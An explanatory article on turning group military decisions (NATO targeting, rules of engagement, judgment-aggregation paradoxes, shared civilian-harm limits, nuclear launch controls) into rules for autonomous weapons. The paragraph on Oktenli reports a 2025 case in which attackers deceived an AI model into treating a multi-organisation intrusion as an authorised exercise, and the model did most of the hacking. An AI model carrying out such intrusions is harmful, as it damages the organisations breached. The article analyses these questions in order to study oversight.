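# Encoding Collective Military Decisions into Rules for Autonomous Weapons and Machine Decision Systems

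## How armed forces decide to use force

Encoding a collective military decision means writing down what a group of people has decided about the use of force, in a form that a machine can act on. The group is usually large. Before an aircraft drops a bomb, politicians set an aim, commanders turn it into tasks, intelligence staff study the target, lawyers advise on it and specialists match a weapon to it. The aircraft receives only short instructions containing coordinates, some limits and a permission. Soldiers also work from short orders, but unlike a bomb in flight, they can ask what the sender of an unclear order meant or notice that the sender never considered the situation they are in.

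An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines and the ship-mounted guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. A decision support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people who then decide.

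Autonomous weapons and machine decision systems enter organisations that already have ways of passing decisions from one person to another. Orders pass down the chain of command, and responsibility passes up it. Superiors cannot decide everything, so they give subordinates delegated authority, which is power to decide within stated limits. Under the 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, a commander may hold "target engagement authority" and may pass it further down if the superior permits, depending on the type of target, the risk and the civilian harm that staff expect. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Subordinates have to interpret this intent, whereas they can check an action against a stated limit. Rules of engagement are the orders in which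 a competent authority states when, where, against whom and how troops may use force.

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object's status can change by the hour. For example, a hotel may become a lawful target while enemy troops sleep in it and lose that status when they leave. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but the law attaches no number to "excessive". The third duty is to take precautions. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) lists them: do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics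 that keep civilian harm low, refrain from a disproportionate attack, call the attack off if the target turns out not to be lawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. The treaty text places some of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which already allows for a group.

### One air strike, from council to cockpit

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and sat in on targeting courses and exercises. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, she describes an illustrative routine mission, drawn largely from those interviews. A piloted F-16 is to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives a much longer account of what happens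 before take-off.

The process starts with the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member states. The council decides that NATO will intervene, states its goal and sets constraints. It also approves the rules of engagement, the level of collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) that the operation may cause, and the target sets, which are broad classes such as air defences or military storage sites. The council has therefore approved a class that includes the compound, probably without ever hearing of it. Ekelhof describes the council's political guidance as often very broad and vague.

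The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns that guidance into military objectives and tasks, which determine the strike's purpose. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof cites, warns that staff absorbed in daily detail can lose sight of that purpose and slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

Intelligence staff first consider which building to hit, and Ekelhof estimates that they do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work. They study the enemy as a set of connected systems, which can take many months, and look for the points where damage would matter most. Others then check whether the intelligence is right. Operations staff and legal advisers ask whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were left alone. The proposed target then goes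 to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, a meeting of legal, political and technical advisers, officers from the land, sea, air and special forces, national representatives and the commander. The commander approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it, for example because there is too little intelligence. An approved target goes on a prioritised list, which under NATO doctrine is a formal order to engage.

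Lawyers advise throughout, but the commander is responsible. To assess proportionality, trained analysts estimate the likely civilian harm, sometimes with a simple decision support system called DCiDE, and the commander then has to judge whether that harm would be excessive. NATO wants the estimate to "aid and not replace" this judgement. Weaponeers, the specialists who match weapons to targets, work out how many bombs of which type are needed. The commander decides which weapons to use on which targets and assigns the mission to the air component, whose planners refine details such as the direction of attack and the way the bomb casing will fragment.

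Ekelhof's ICRC post describes an airstrike in which little is left to decide by the time the pilot is briefed. The target package contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the damage estimate (low, provided the crew follow the prescribed precautions), the recommended weapons, the exact aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. Procedure requires positive identification at this stage, but cloud hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on checks that others made before take-off. Because the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, the pilot may well be allowed to strike without calling headquarters. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself down. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a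 legal analysis.

The pilot can still choose not to press the switch, and sometimes has a duty not to. Following treaty law, NATO requires its forces to call off or pause a strike once it is clear that they would hit something other than a military target or cause excessive civilian harm. In thick cloud, though, the pilot can observe almost nothing about the target from the cockpit. If a family had moved into the compound that afternoon, someone else would have to tell the pilot by radio.

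Ekelhof chose conditions that leave a pilot very little to do: a fixed target, long planning and no visibility. Her ICRC post acknowledges that the pilot's role in keeping an attack lawful may be quite different when targets appear at short notice. But pilots on such missions do not always have more information, because headquarters may tell them so little in flight that they do not know what type of target it is.

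People disagree about whether pressing the switch under these conditions amounts to meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must keep a real, not nominal, part in decisions to use force. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without clear awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof thinks control is spread over many people and phases, so we should examine whether the organisation as a whole has it. Roorda puts more weight on the last moment at which people can still change the outcome. That moment is the trigger pull for a sniper, and the launch for a weapon sent to find and attack tanks in an area. Under Roorda's test, whoever lets events pass that point should know the situation, how the weapon behaves, what might change before impact, how good the intelligence is, and what law and orders require. On the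 clouded night that person is the pilot, but other people hold most of that knowledge. The test can still work only if the pilot may rely on them, and then it is hard to avoid asking, as Ekelhof does, whether the organisation as a whole has control.

### Three ways of deciding together

The strike is a collective decision in more than one sense, and the differences matter once somebody tries to write it down.

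Armed forces decide to use force mostly by dividing the work. Analysts are responsible for the intelligence, weaponeers for the choice of bomb, and the council for the overall aim. Each largely accepts the others' conclusions, so nobody has to understand the whole decision. NATO requires staff to keep formal records of how they reached their decisions and what advice they received, but the pilot gets the aim point and a summary without the reasoning behind them.

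At some points a concurrence rule applies, meaning that an action may proceed only if several named people or posts each approve it. NATO has something close to this when a member state lends aircraft, because that state keeps an approval authority who can veto its part in a strike. A strike by a Danish aircraft, for example, might need approval from both the NATO commander and the Danish representative. A machine can enforce such a rule fairly easily, since it only has to check that all the approvals have arrived, without assessing the reasons for them.

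The members of a group can also deliberate, arguing until they reach one view, possibly one that none of them held at the start. The targeting board does some of this, but formally its discussion informs a commander, who then decides. The council is closer to pure deliberation because it has to reach a position of its own. Deriving a group position from the members' separate yes-or-no answers, which theorists call judgment aggregation, is harder than it sounds.

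### Rules of engagement and national caveats

Rules of engagement apply at every stage of the process. The council approves them at the start, staff test each target against them, and the crew fly under them. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work on US military law, says they serve to pass guidance on force from the President, the Secretary of Defense and subordinate commanders to units in the field, to control the change from peacetime to combat, and to help planning. They keep commanders in line with national policy, especially when those commanders may be out of contact with higher authority. In that respect, the rules were a way to make decisions in advance for commanders who could not ask for instructions, well before anyone proposed giving them to a machine.

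Actual rules of engagement are generally secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a public model, written by officers from four countries as a menu of numbered rules with blanks to fill in. Rule 30A permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within an area that the drafter specifies. Rule 31A requires visual identification of the target. Rule 31B requires visual identification plus some combination of other means, such as thermal imaging or an electronic signal that marks friendly aircraft. Under either 31A or 31B, the F-16 could hardly have bombed the compound through cloud unless someone else could see it. Someone up the chain of command had to foresee bad weather and write the rule to allow for it. Under the handbook, commanders must also assume that, apart from self-defence, they have no authority for anything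 the rules leave out.

Each level of command may tighten the rules it receives but may never exceed them, and no rule may permit what the law forbids. A government may accept less civilian harm than the law allows. A force commander may go further and forbid any attack likely to hurt children, or order troops to disable an object instead of destroying it. A higher commander can also "retain" a rule, as Cole and colleagues put it, so that it has no effect until that commander releases it for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. Anyone who finds the rules unclear or unsuitable must ask for clarification or a change, and the handbook supplies standard messages for the request and the reply.

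According to *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter by an author at the United States Military Academy, junior officers seldom see the full rules. Troops often carry a summary on a card. Air defence crews get an even shorter instruction, a weapons control status of hold, tight or free, which sets how certain they must be about a target before firing.

Parts of this process already resemble a computer program. Cole and colleagues' model checklist for attacks has eleven steps, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. Step two is to check whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, which software could already do. Step ten is also a yes-or-no question, but it requires a judgment about whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and the checklist gives no method for making that judgment. Step eleven permits the attack but adds a duty to reassess it if circumstances change.

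Coalition operations add national caveats, which are restrictions that a state places on what its own forces may do within the coalition. States impose them partly because they have signed different treaties and interpret shared ones differently. Their domestic laws also differ, for instance on whether troops may use deadly force to protect property, and some governments want to take fewer risks with civilian lives than the law allows. NATO acknowledges that its members disagree about what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, so one ally could consider a person a lawful target while another considers the same person a protected civilian. Each contributing state can post a representative at headquarters with authority to approve targets, who refers any target beyond that authority to the capital.

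Cole and colleagues advise coalitions to negotiate over such differences rather than settle for the lowest common denominator. Where differences remain, allies should share them "whenever feasible", and the handbook includes a table for setting each country's rules side by side. Secrecy hinders this sharing. A machine serving a coalition would therefore need to identify which country each aircraft belongs to, and it could not apply a caveat which that country had never disclosed.

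### Which part goes to the machine

Machines already performed some tasks in the F-16's mission. A computer suggested when to release the bomb, the bomb steered itself, and software may have helped estimate the damage. People still set the objective, chose the target and weapon, and made the legal judgement. If the weapon receives a target profile, an area and a time limit instead of coordinates, it takes over part of the choice of target. The ICRC concludes that commanders must then judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period. Roorda thinks planners can do this in many situations by limiting the area, the time span and the range of targets. The ICRC is more doubtful, considering such a judgement possible only under strict limits, and it wants a treaty banning the use of these weapons against people.

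A decision support system that proposes targets enters the process during the analysts' work, perhaps months before anyone has thought about a weapon. A pilot or a board may still give the final approval, but the system may have shaped most of what they approve. Asking whether a person gave that approval is therefore less useful than asking which part of the group's decision people have handed to a system: the objective, the target, the legal assessment, the weapon or the timing.

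## Why a group's decision is hard to split into instructions

Before a machine can take over part of a group's decision, someone has to state what the group decided about that part. This step can go wrong even when every member reasons well and the drafter copies their answers correctly.

### Three officers and one building

In a hypothetical case, three officers must decide whether to strike a building. They agree that a strike requires the building to be a military objective and the expected civilian harm to be acceptable. Officer C doubts that the building is a military objective, so C answers the question about harm on the assumption that it is.

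| | Military objective? | Harm acceptable? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Officer B | yes | no | no |
| Officer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each officer's answers are consistent, but the group's are not. The officers vote two to one that the building is military, two to one that the harm is acceptable, and two to one against a strike. A drafter could report these votes accurately and still program a machine to either attack or hold its fire. If the drafter enters the group's answers about the building and the harm, and programs the machine to attack when both are yes, it will attack. If the drafter enters the group's answer about the strike instead, it will hold its fire.

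Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as a general problem for groups, called the discursive dilemma. They also describe a more extreme case, in which three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would accept the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable, but each rejects a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore passes two to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the strike had a third condition, such as the weapon being accurate enough, three officers voting on each condition could likewise send a machine on an attack that none of them supports.

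The drafter can record only the conclusion for a bomb with coordinates, because the officers voted on that building. But an autonomous weapon system with a target profile will encounter objects that nobody voted on, and a vote against striking one building doesn't settle whether to strike the next. The drafter therefore has to supply the premises in a general form, and the system has to combine them itself.

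### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with some other way of counting does not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They assume that each person is fully rational. A person's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from them). They then set three conditions for any procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

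- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members swap judgments with one another, so nobody's view has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

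The theorem is that no procedure meeting all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's decision on a statement can depend only on how many officers support it, and statements with equal support must be treated alike. Two of the three officers support each of the statements "the building is military", "the harm is acceptable", and "these two statements are not both true", so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness commits it to saying that the building is not military, that the harm is not acceptable, and that the building is military and the harm acceptable. This is also a contradiction, so the group cannot be consistent whether the rule requires one vote, two or three.

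Later theorems ruled out some obvious ways around this problem. List's (2011) review, *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports Pauly and van Hees's result that if we drop anonymity and keep the other conditions, the only procedures left are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's judgments always become the group's.

### What each procedure gives up

Letting one commander decide gives up anonymity, the condition that every member's judgment counts equally. The commander's judgments count as the group's, and they are consistent because one rational person holds them all. This is the traditional military solution, and it works as long as the commander actually judges every question.

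A premise-by-premise procedure gives up systematicity. The officers vote on whether the building is military and whether the harm is acceptable, and the results logically determine the decision to strike, whatever the officers think of the strike itself. The checklist by Cole and colleagues has this form, which is the easiest to program.

List points out that people can manipulate such a procedure. Officer B, who thinks the harm is unacceptable, can block the strike by dishonestly voting that the building is not military. The group's records then describe the building as civilian, and software that later draws on those records will treat B's tactical vote as a fact about the building. The members may also disagree about which questions to treat as premises, and List and Pettit see no independent test that would settle this.

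Under a concurrence rule, a group's judgments can be incomplete. If all three officers must agree before the group accepts anything, the group accepts neither that the building is military nor that it is not. People can leave a question open, but a machine needs an instruction for that case, and the usual one is to hold fire. List warns that groups which require broad agreement risk stalemate, because a small minority can block any judgment. Stalemate may be tolerable when the question is whether to bomb a depot next week, but holding fire could be the worst choice for a ship with a missile coming towards it.

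A rule that requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity can still mislead a machine. List shows that in a case like this one, a threshold above two-thirds keeps the group from contradicting itself. For example, suppose seven officers need five votes to accept anything. Five accept that the building is military and five accept the harm, but only three accept both, so three favour the strike and four oppose it. Neither side has five votes, so the group has no position on the strike. A machine that receives the two accepted premises will infer the conclusion and attack, although only three of the seven officers support the strike.

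List and Pettit also consider groups whose members come to think more alike, which means dropping the universal domain condition. Majority judgments are consistent if the members can be ordered, perhaps from most cautious to most permissive, so that on every question all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Discussion in a targeting board might produce such an ordering, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand, so the machine's designer has to plan for cases where it doesn't.

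Drafters cannot remove the dilemma, but they can prevent its worst result, the attack in the table, by requiring a yes on both premises and on the strike itself. The machine would then have a record in which the group accepts the reasons for a strike but rejects the strike. This rule would protect the building in this case, but the record would be useless as guidance for any other building.

### Armies do not vote

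An officer might object that the theorem concerns voting, and armed forces do not vote on targets. The commander decides after hearing the staff's advice.

This is true of a commander who thinks through every question personally. But commanders have staff sections so that they do not have to, and deferring to those sections brings the problem back even without a vote. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies groups that let experts decide the questions they know best. In its example, half of a committee's members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other half's. The committee defers to both and so has to conclude that warming will occur, which every member denies.

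Suppose the intelligence section is sure that a building is a command post but thinks that a strike would kill too many people in the flats next door. The section that estimates civilian harm thinks that the flats are empty but doubts that the building is a command post. Both sections would advise against the strike. The commander asks each only about its own subject, is told that the building is military and that the harm is acceptable, and approves the strike. Dietrich and List prove that a group can override its members' unanimous judgment in this way under any procedure that gives two people or subgroups the final word on one question each, if the procedure must handle any combination of views and the questions are logically connected in a fairly mild way.

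Staff sections often have no opinion outside their own field, so the commander has no unanimous objection to override. But this may also mean that nobody below the commander has considered the strike as a whole. A commander who suspects trouble can ask both sections, "Would you do it?" Software that instead combines one data field from each section will record any doubts they have only if somebody has designed a field for them.

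Decisions by boards and coalitions are closer to votes. A commander may formally decide alone but still follow a board's majority on each point it discusses. In a coalition, one ally may decide who counts as a lawful target while another estimates the civilian harm. Combining these judgments in a shared target file can lead to a strike that neither government would have approved.

The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes bear on the later one, even if different majorities carried them. Standing orders can accumulate in the same way, as when a headquarters approves fuel depots as targets one month, tightens the limit on civilian harm the next, and later orders the destruction of every depot in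 a crowded town. A staff officer would ask a superior which order prevails, but a machine needs a rule for deciding. List notes that when earlier decisions constrain later ones, whoever sets the sequence can influence the result.

### Ten deaths and eight machines

Some group decisions set a limit on a total. In another constructed example, a headquarters sends out eight armed machines and decides that the whole operation may risk at most 10 civilian deaths. The drafter has to turn that limit into instructions for each machine.

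Suppose a headquarters sets a limit of 10 expected deaths for eight machines together. If each machine receives the full limit, all eight can obey their orders while their strikes are expected to kill up to 80 people. If the drafter divides the limit equally, each machine gets 1.25. No machine can then carry out a strike expected to kill 4 people, although the headquarters would have allowed two such strikes. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), a paper on planning robot routes, describes equal division of a risk limit as simple but generally conservative.

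An unequal division wastes less. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) describes a method for robots that share one limit on total risk. One option is to give each robot a starting share in proportion to the risk of its preferred route. If some robots then cannot find a route within their shares, the algorithm adds up the shortfall and transfers unused risk from the others. For the eight machines, a human planner who expected two high-risk strikes could allot 4 to each of two machines and divide the remaining 2 among the other six. The planner would need to know in advance where the high-risk targets will be. The people living under those two machines would also bear most of the risk, which the headquarters did not decide when it agreed on the limit of 10.

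The alternative is a shared running total. Before a machine fires, it checks how much of the 10 remains and reserves what it needs. But if the machines have used 6 and two of them check the total in the same second, both find 4 left, each fires a strike that uses 4, and the total reaches 14. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same fault in databases that keep copies of a counter in several data centres. When two copies change the counter at once, neither can detect in time that the limit has been exceeded. One solution is to make the copies take turns, which requires constant communication. Another is to let a central server control the count, but then work can stop whenever that server is unreachable.

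Balegas and colleagues instead divide the remaining allowance into rights and distribute these among the copies. A copy can use its own rights without contacting the others. If it needs more, it requests a transfer, and if it cannot get enough, it refuses the operation. Because each copy is the only one to record the rights it uses or gives away, it may undercount its rights when notice of a transfer to it arrives late, but it never overcounts them. In their tests on a cloud database, the limit held and the method avoided most of the delay that constant coordination causes.

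With eight machines holding 1.25 each, a machine must reach at least three others to make the strike that uses 4, since three machines together hold only 3.75. If the radio links fail and leave two separate groups of four, each group holds 5 and can make one such strike, for a total of 8. If the split is three and five, the group of three can make none. A machine that has lost all contact can do almost nothing, even if the other seven have not fired. When the enemy destroys a machine, its unused share is lost. The headquarters could reissue that share, but if the machine has only lost contact and is still flying, the operation could exceed its limit.

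The system therefore fails by forbidding strikes that the group would have allowed. A designer could instead let a machine without contact rely on the last total it received, but this would sometimes break the limit. The people who set the limit should decide which failure to accept. They may never have considered the question, because a human headquarters would have dealt with a lost connection when it happened.

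A database counter records exactly what happened, whereas a weapon has to reserve an estimate of the deaths a strike will cause. A strike expected to kill 4 people may kill nobody, or 9. Even perfect software guarantees only that the estimated deaths total no more than 10. Someone still has to decide whether to correct the total after each strike, and whose evidence to use.

Careful drafting can solve much of this problem. The order can state what counts towards the total, who holds each share, who may transfer it and what a machine must do when it loses contact. Solving the rest depends on working communication links and good estimates.

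Limits like the 10 are policy, since the law sets no fixed number for a strike or an operation. An attack that stays below them can still be unlawful, because risking even one life can be disproportionate if the attack gains almost nothing. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, a 2026 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires.

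Real orders have limited both the number of civilians endangered by each strike and the total. In December 2024, Ynetnews summarised a New York Times investigation that drew on dozens of Israeli military documents and more than 100 interviews. On 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, an order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes in Gaza that endangered up to 20 civilians each. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. A further order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, which 25 strikes at the 20-civilian maximum would reach. Two days later the military reportedly removed the daily limit, so officers could approve any number of strikes they considered lawful, with no numerical limit on the total number of civilians endangered.

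People disagreed about what the 500 meant. Military sources described it as a precaution that limited the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. The Israeli military confirmed that its rules for approving strikes changed after 7 October, and maintained that its forces had consistently followed the law. Software would apply a maximum of 500 in the same way under either reading, whereas people would act differently depending on whether they treated the number as a warning or as an amount they were free to use.

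### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

A running total works for harm that adds up along a single scale, but some harm arises only from a combination of strikes. Suppose three machines are operating near a town. The first destroys a bridge and the second craters a road junction, both to block enemy supplies, and the third hits an electricity substation that powers a radar. Each strike is within the machine's orders and has a low estimate of civilian harm. By evening the town has no way out and no power for its water pumps, although nobody decided to cut it off and no single approval would look wrong on review.

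Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that when software agents string together hundreds of small decisions a minute, checking each action in isolation cannot reveal where the sequence is heading. His main case is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, from scouting networks to collecting passwords. The case is imperfect evidence, because the attackers had also misled the model into treating the work as an authorised defensive exercise. That deception may have mattered more than how harmless each step looked.

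Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI system to hold any high-stakes action until the mechanism has confirmed the authority to act, and to abort if it cannot do so in time. This would help when the last step is visibly dangerous, but it would do little in the case of the town, because the third strike looks no more serious than the first.

The people drafting an order can prevent the combinations they foresee. They could include a condition on the overall situation, such as "keep at least one road out of the town open". The machines would then have to share an up-to-date picture of the roads, including damage by artillery or by an ally, and lost links would cause the same trouble as before. Combinations that nobody foresees will still be missing from the order. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests finding more of them beforehand by running a swarm through many fast simulations,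 showing people the range of results, and using what they learn to write guidance. This helps as far as the simulation resembles the real place. For example, a simulation that omits the water pumps will not show that the town loses its water.

### Wording that a group could agree on

Groups sometimes agree on vague wording because they have not agreed on what it covers. Suppose two allies negotiate an order to attack enemy armour "near the border". One government means within 5 kilometres and the other within 20. Each knows or suspects that they differ, but both sign because "near" lets them present a common position. A human commander can follow such an order by staying close to the border, or by telephoning before going further. A programmer has to enter a specific distance, which settles a dispute the two governments chose to leave open.

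International talks on autonomous weapons also rely on terms that leave room for interpretation. Devitt observes that the limits of "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" are subjective and ambiguous, so whether people have such control over very fast systems depends on what the words mean. The draft text for the final session of UN expert talks, which opened in Geneva on 31 August 2026, uses the word "select" to define an autonomous weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, that word separates such weapons from decision support systems, yet it has received strikingly little attention. These examples show that states can negotiate for a long time without settling the meaning of a word that an engineer would need to define at the start, though they don't prove that anyone chose the wording for its vagueness.

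Better drafting does not remove this kind of vagueness, because a more precise text would be a new decision, which the group might refuse to make. The drafter can still avoid choosing a side by programming only what the members agree on. In the border example, the machine could attack within 5 kilometres, never attack beyond 20, and refer anything in between to people. But the allies would have to reveal what they meant by "near", which they may have had good reasons to keep to themselves, and someone would have to be available to decide the referred cases.

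Vague wording can also delegate authority. A superior who orders "reasonable" precautions may trust the commander on the spot to decide what is reasonable. In that case, the members aren't hiding a disagreement, and the drafter can preserve their decision by referring the question to that commander. It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether vague wording reflects disagreement or delegation, so the drafter has to ask the people who wrote it.

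### Reasons that never reach the order

The last difficulty can arise even when the order is clear. Three officers agree at midnight to destroy a bridge between five and seven in the morning, because an enemy convoy will cross it at dawn. The order contains the coordinates, the weapon and the times, but not the reason. At four o'clock the convoy turns back. A machine given only the order will destroy the bridge on schedule. The strike may now bring far less military advantage than the officers expected, so harm they had considered acceptable could be excessive.

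An easy improvement is to add the reason as a condition, such as "strike only if the convoy is approaching". This works if the drafter realises that the reason might not hold and if the machine, or someone in contact with it, can observe the convoy. Commanders similarly give human subordinates the purpose of an order, known as commander's intent, but to turn a stated purpose into conditions that a machine can test, the drafter has to guess in advance which events will matter.

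A decision is harder to split into instructions when the officers had different reasons for it. Perhaps one wanted to stop the convoy, another wanted to isolate a garrison across the river, and the third was keeping a promise to an ally. They all voted for the strike, so they never had to agree on why. List calls such procedures conclusion-based because the group votes only on what to do and forms no judgment on the premises. The group therefore has no collective reason for the drafter to write down. If the convoy turns back, one officer's reason no longer applies, and only the three officers can decide whether the remaining two reasons justify the strike.

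## Nuclear launch controls and the rule that several people must agree

The officers in a nuclear missile crew only have to agree that an order is genuine and then carry it out together. They do not choose the target or the reason for attacking it. Because so little depends on their judgment, engineers could enforce the requirement for agreement with switches, wiring and locks, and US forces have relied on such machinery since the 1960s.

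### Keys, crews and votes

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present at many stages of work on nuclear weapons, including maintenance. The US Air Force's aim, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, is that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". That covers mistakes as well as sabotage, so the second person has to know the task well enough to notice an error. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* records a 2013 exception allowing people to break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens personnel or the weapon. A war plan exercise does not count as such an emergency.

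At the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the US land-based intercontinental missiles, the equipment enforces the rule. Two officers share a 24-hour shift 60 feet underground. When a launch message arrives, they verify that it is authentic and confirm each step of a long checklist aloud, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported after a demonstration for journalists. Both officers must then turn their keys or switches at the same moment. At Delta One, a Cold War launch centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

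Turning the keys sends only one "launch vote". According to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles, a launch requires votes from two separate crews, so that no single centre can launch on its own. At Delta One, the second vote could come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Once it arrived, the ten missiles would start to launch, and the crew would finish its mission in less than five minutes.

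### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, prevents anyone from arming or firing a nuclear weapon until someone enters an authorised code. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin says these locks are meant to stop enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured U.S. troops, and allies. He notes in his slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), that stopping allies was the original motivation.

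By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries. After a congressional committee reported on how poorly some of them were protected, President Kennedy halted their further spread among NATO allies, and a government weapons laboratory rushed to develop coded locks for them. Senior generals resisted. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, they took Kennedy's order as a sign that he distrusted the US military, but records show that he was worried about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning the bases. The generals also wanted weapons that would always work when ordered, and a crew that lost contact with whoever held the code might be unable to unlock its weapon.

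Requiring two keys stops one person from acting alone, but it does not stop everyone at a base from using a weapon without permission if they all agree to do so. A coded lock adds protection against this because even a unanimous group needs a code withheld by someone higher in the chain of command.

A launch control that relies on a code works only if the people who manage it keep the code secret. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had once set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have made it useless as a secret. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, replied that Blair had confused the locks on weapons with a different system that controls missile launches. This correction concerns which device had the code and does not settle whether the Air Force set it to zeros.

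### One person decides

Keys, votes and codes determine who must act and whether the order is authentic, but not whether the order is wise or the attack it answers is real. In the United States, authority to use nuclear weapons comes only from the president. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* traces this arrangement to the start of the atomic age. The president may consult advisers but does not need their approval. The rule that several people must agree applies only to those who carry out the order.

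China also gives this authority to one person. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

Adding another key in the underground launch center would not close this gap. A missile crew has only minutes to act and cannot see the intelligence behind an order, so its members could do little more than guess whether the order was wise. Requiring their judgment would also give junior officers a veto over an elected president. It would make more sense to require a second approval from someone near the president who sees the same briefings and has the standing to refuse. But the rules would then have to cover what happens if that person is dead or unreachable, and there would be one more person an enemy could kill to prevent retaliation.

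Crews may still refuse an order they recognise as unlawful. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of US launch authority, treats legal ambiguity and the fragility of norms as problems in their own right. A code can prove that a message came from the right person, but not that the order is lawful.

### The arithmetic of agreement

A concurrence rule makes wrongful approvals less likely and wrongful refusals more likely. Suppose each person wrongly approves 10 per cent of the actions that ought to be refused and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of those that ought to go ahead, and that their errors are independent. If three people must all approve, the chance that they approve an action that ought to be refused is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The chance that they all approve a justified action is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so at least one person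 blocks a justified action 27.1 per cent of the time.

| People who must all approve | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

Most people would accept many wrongly blocked nuclear launches to avoid one that is wrongly approved, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile would not accept that tradeoff for their own defensive fire. Software that requires several officers to approve a drone strike involves the same tradeoff between wrongly blocking and wrongly approving an action.

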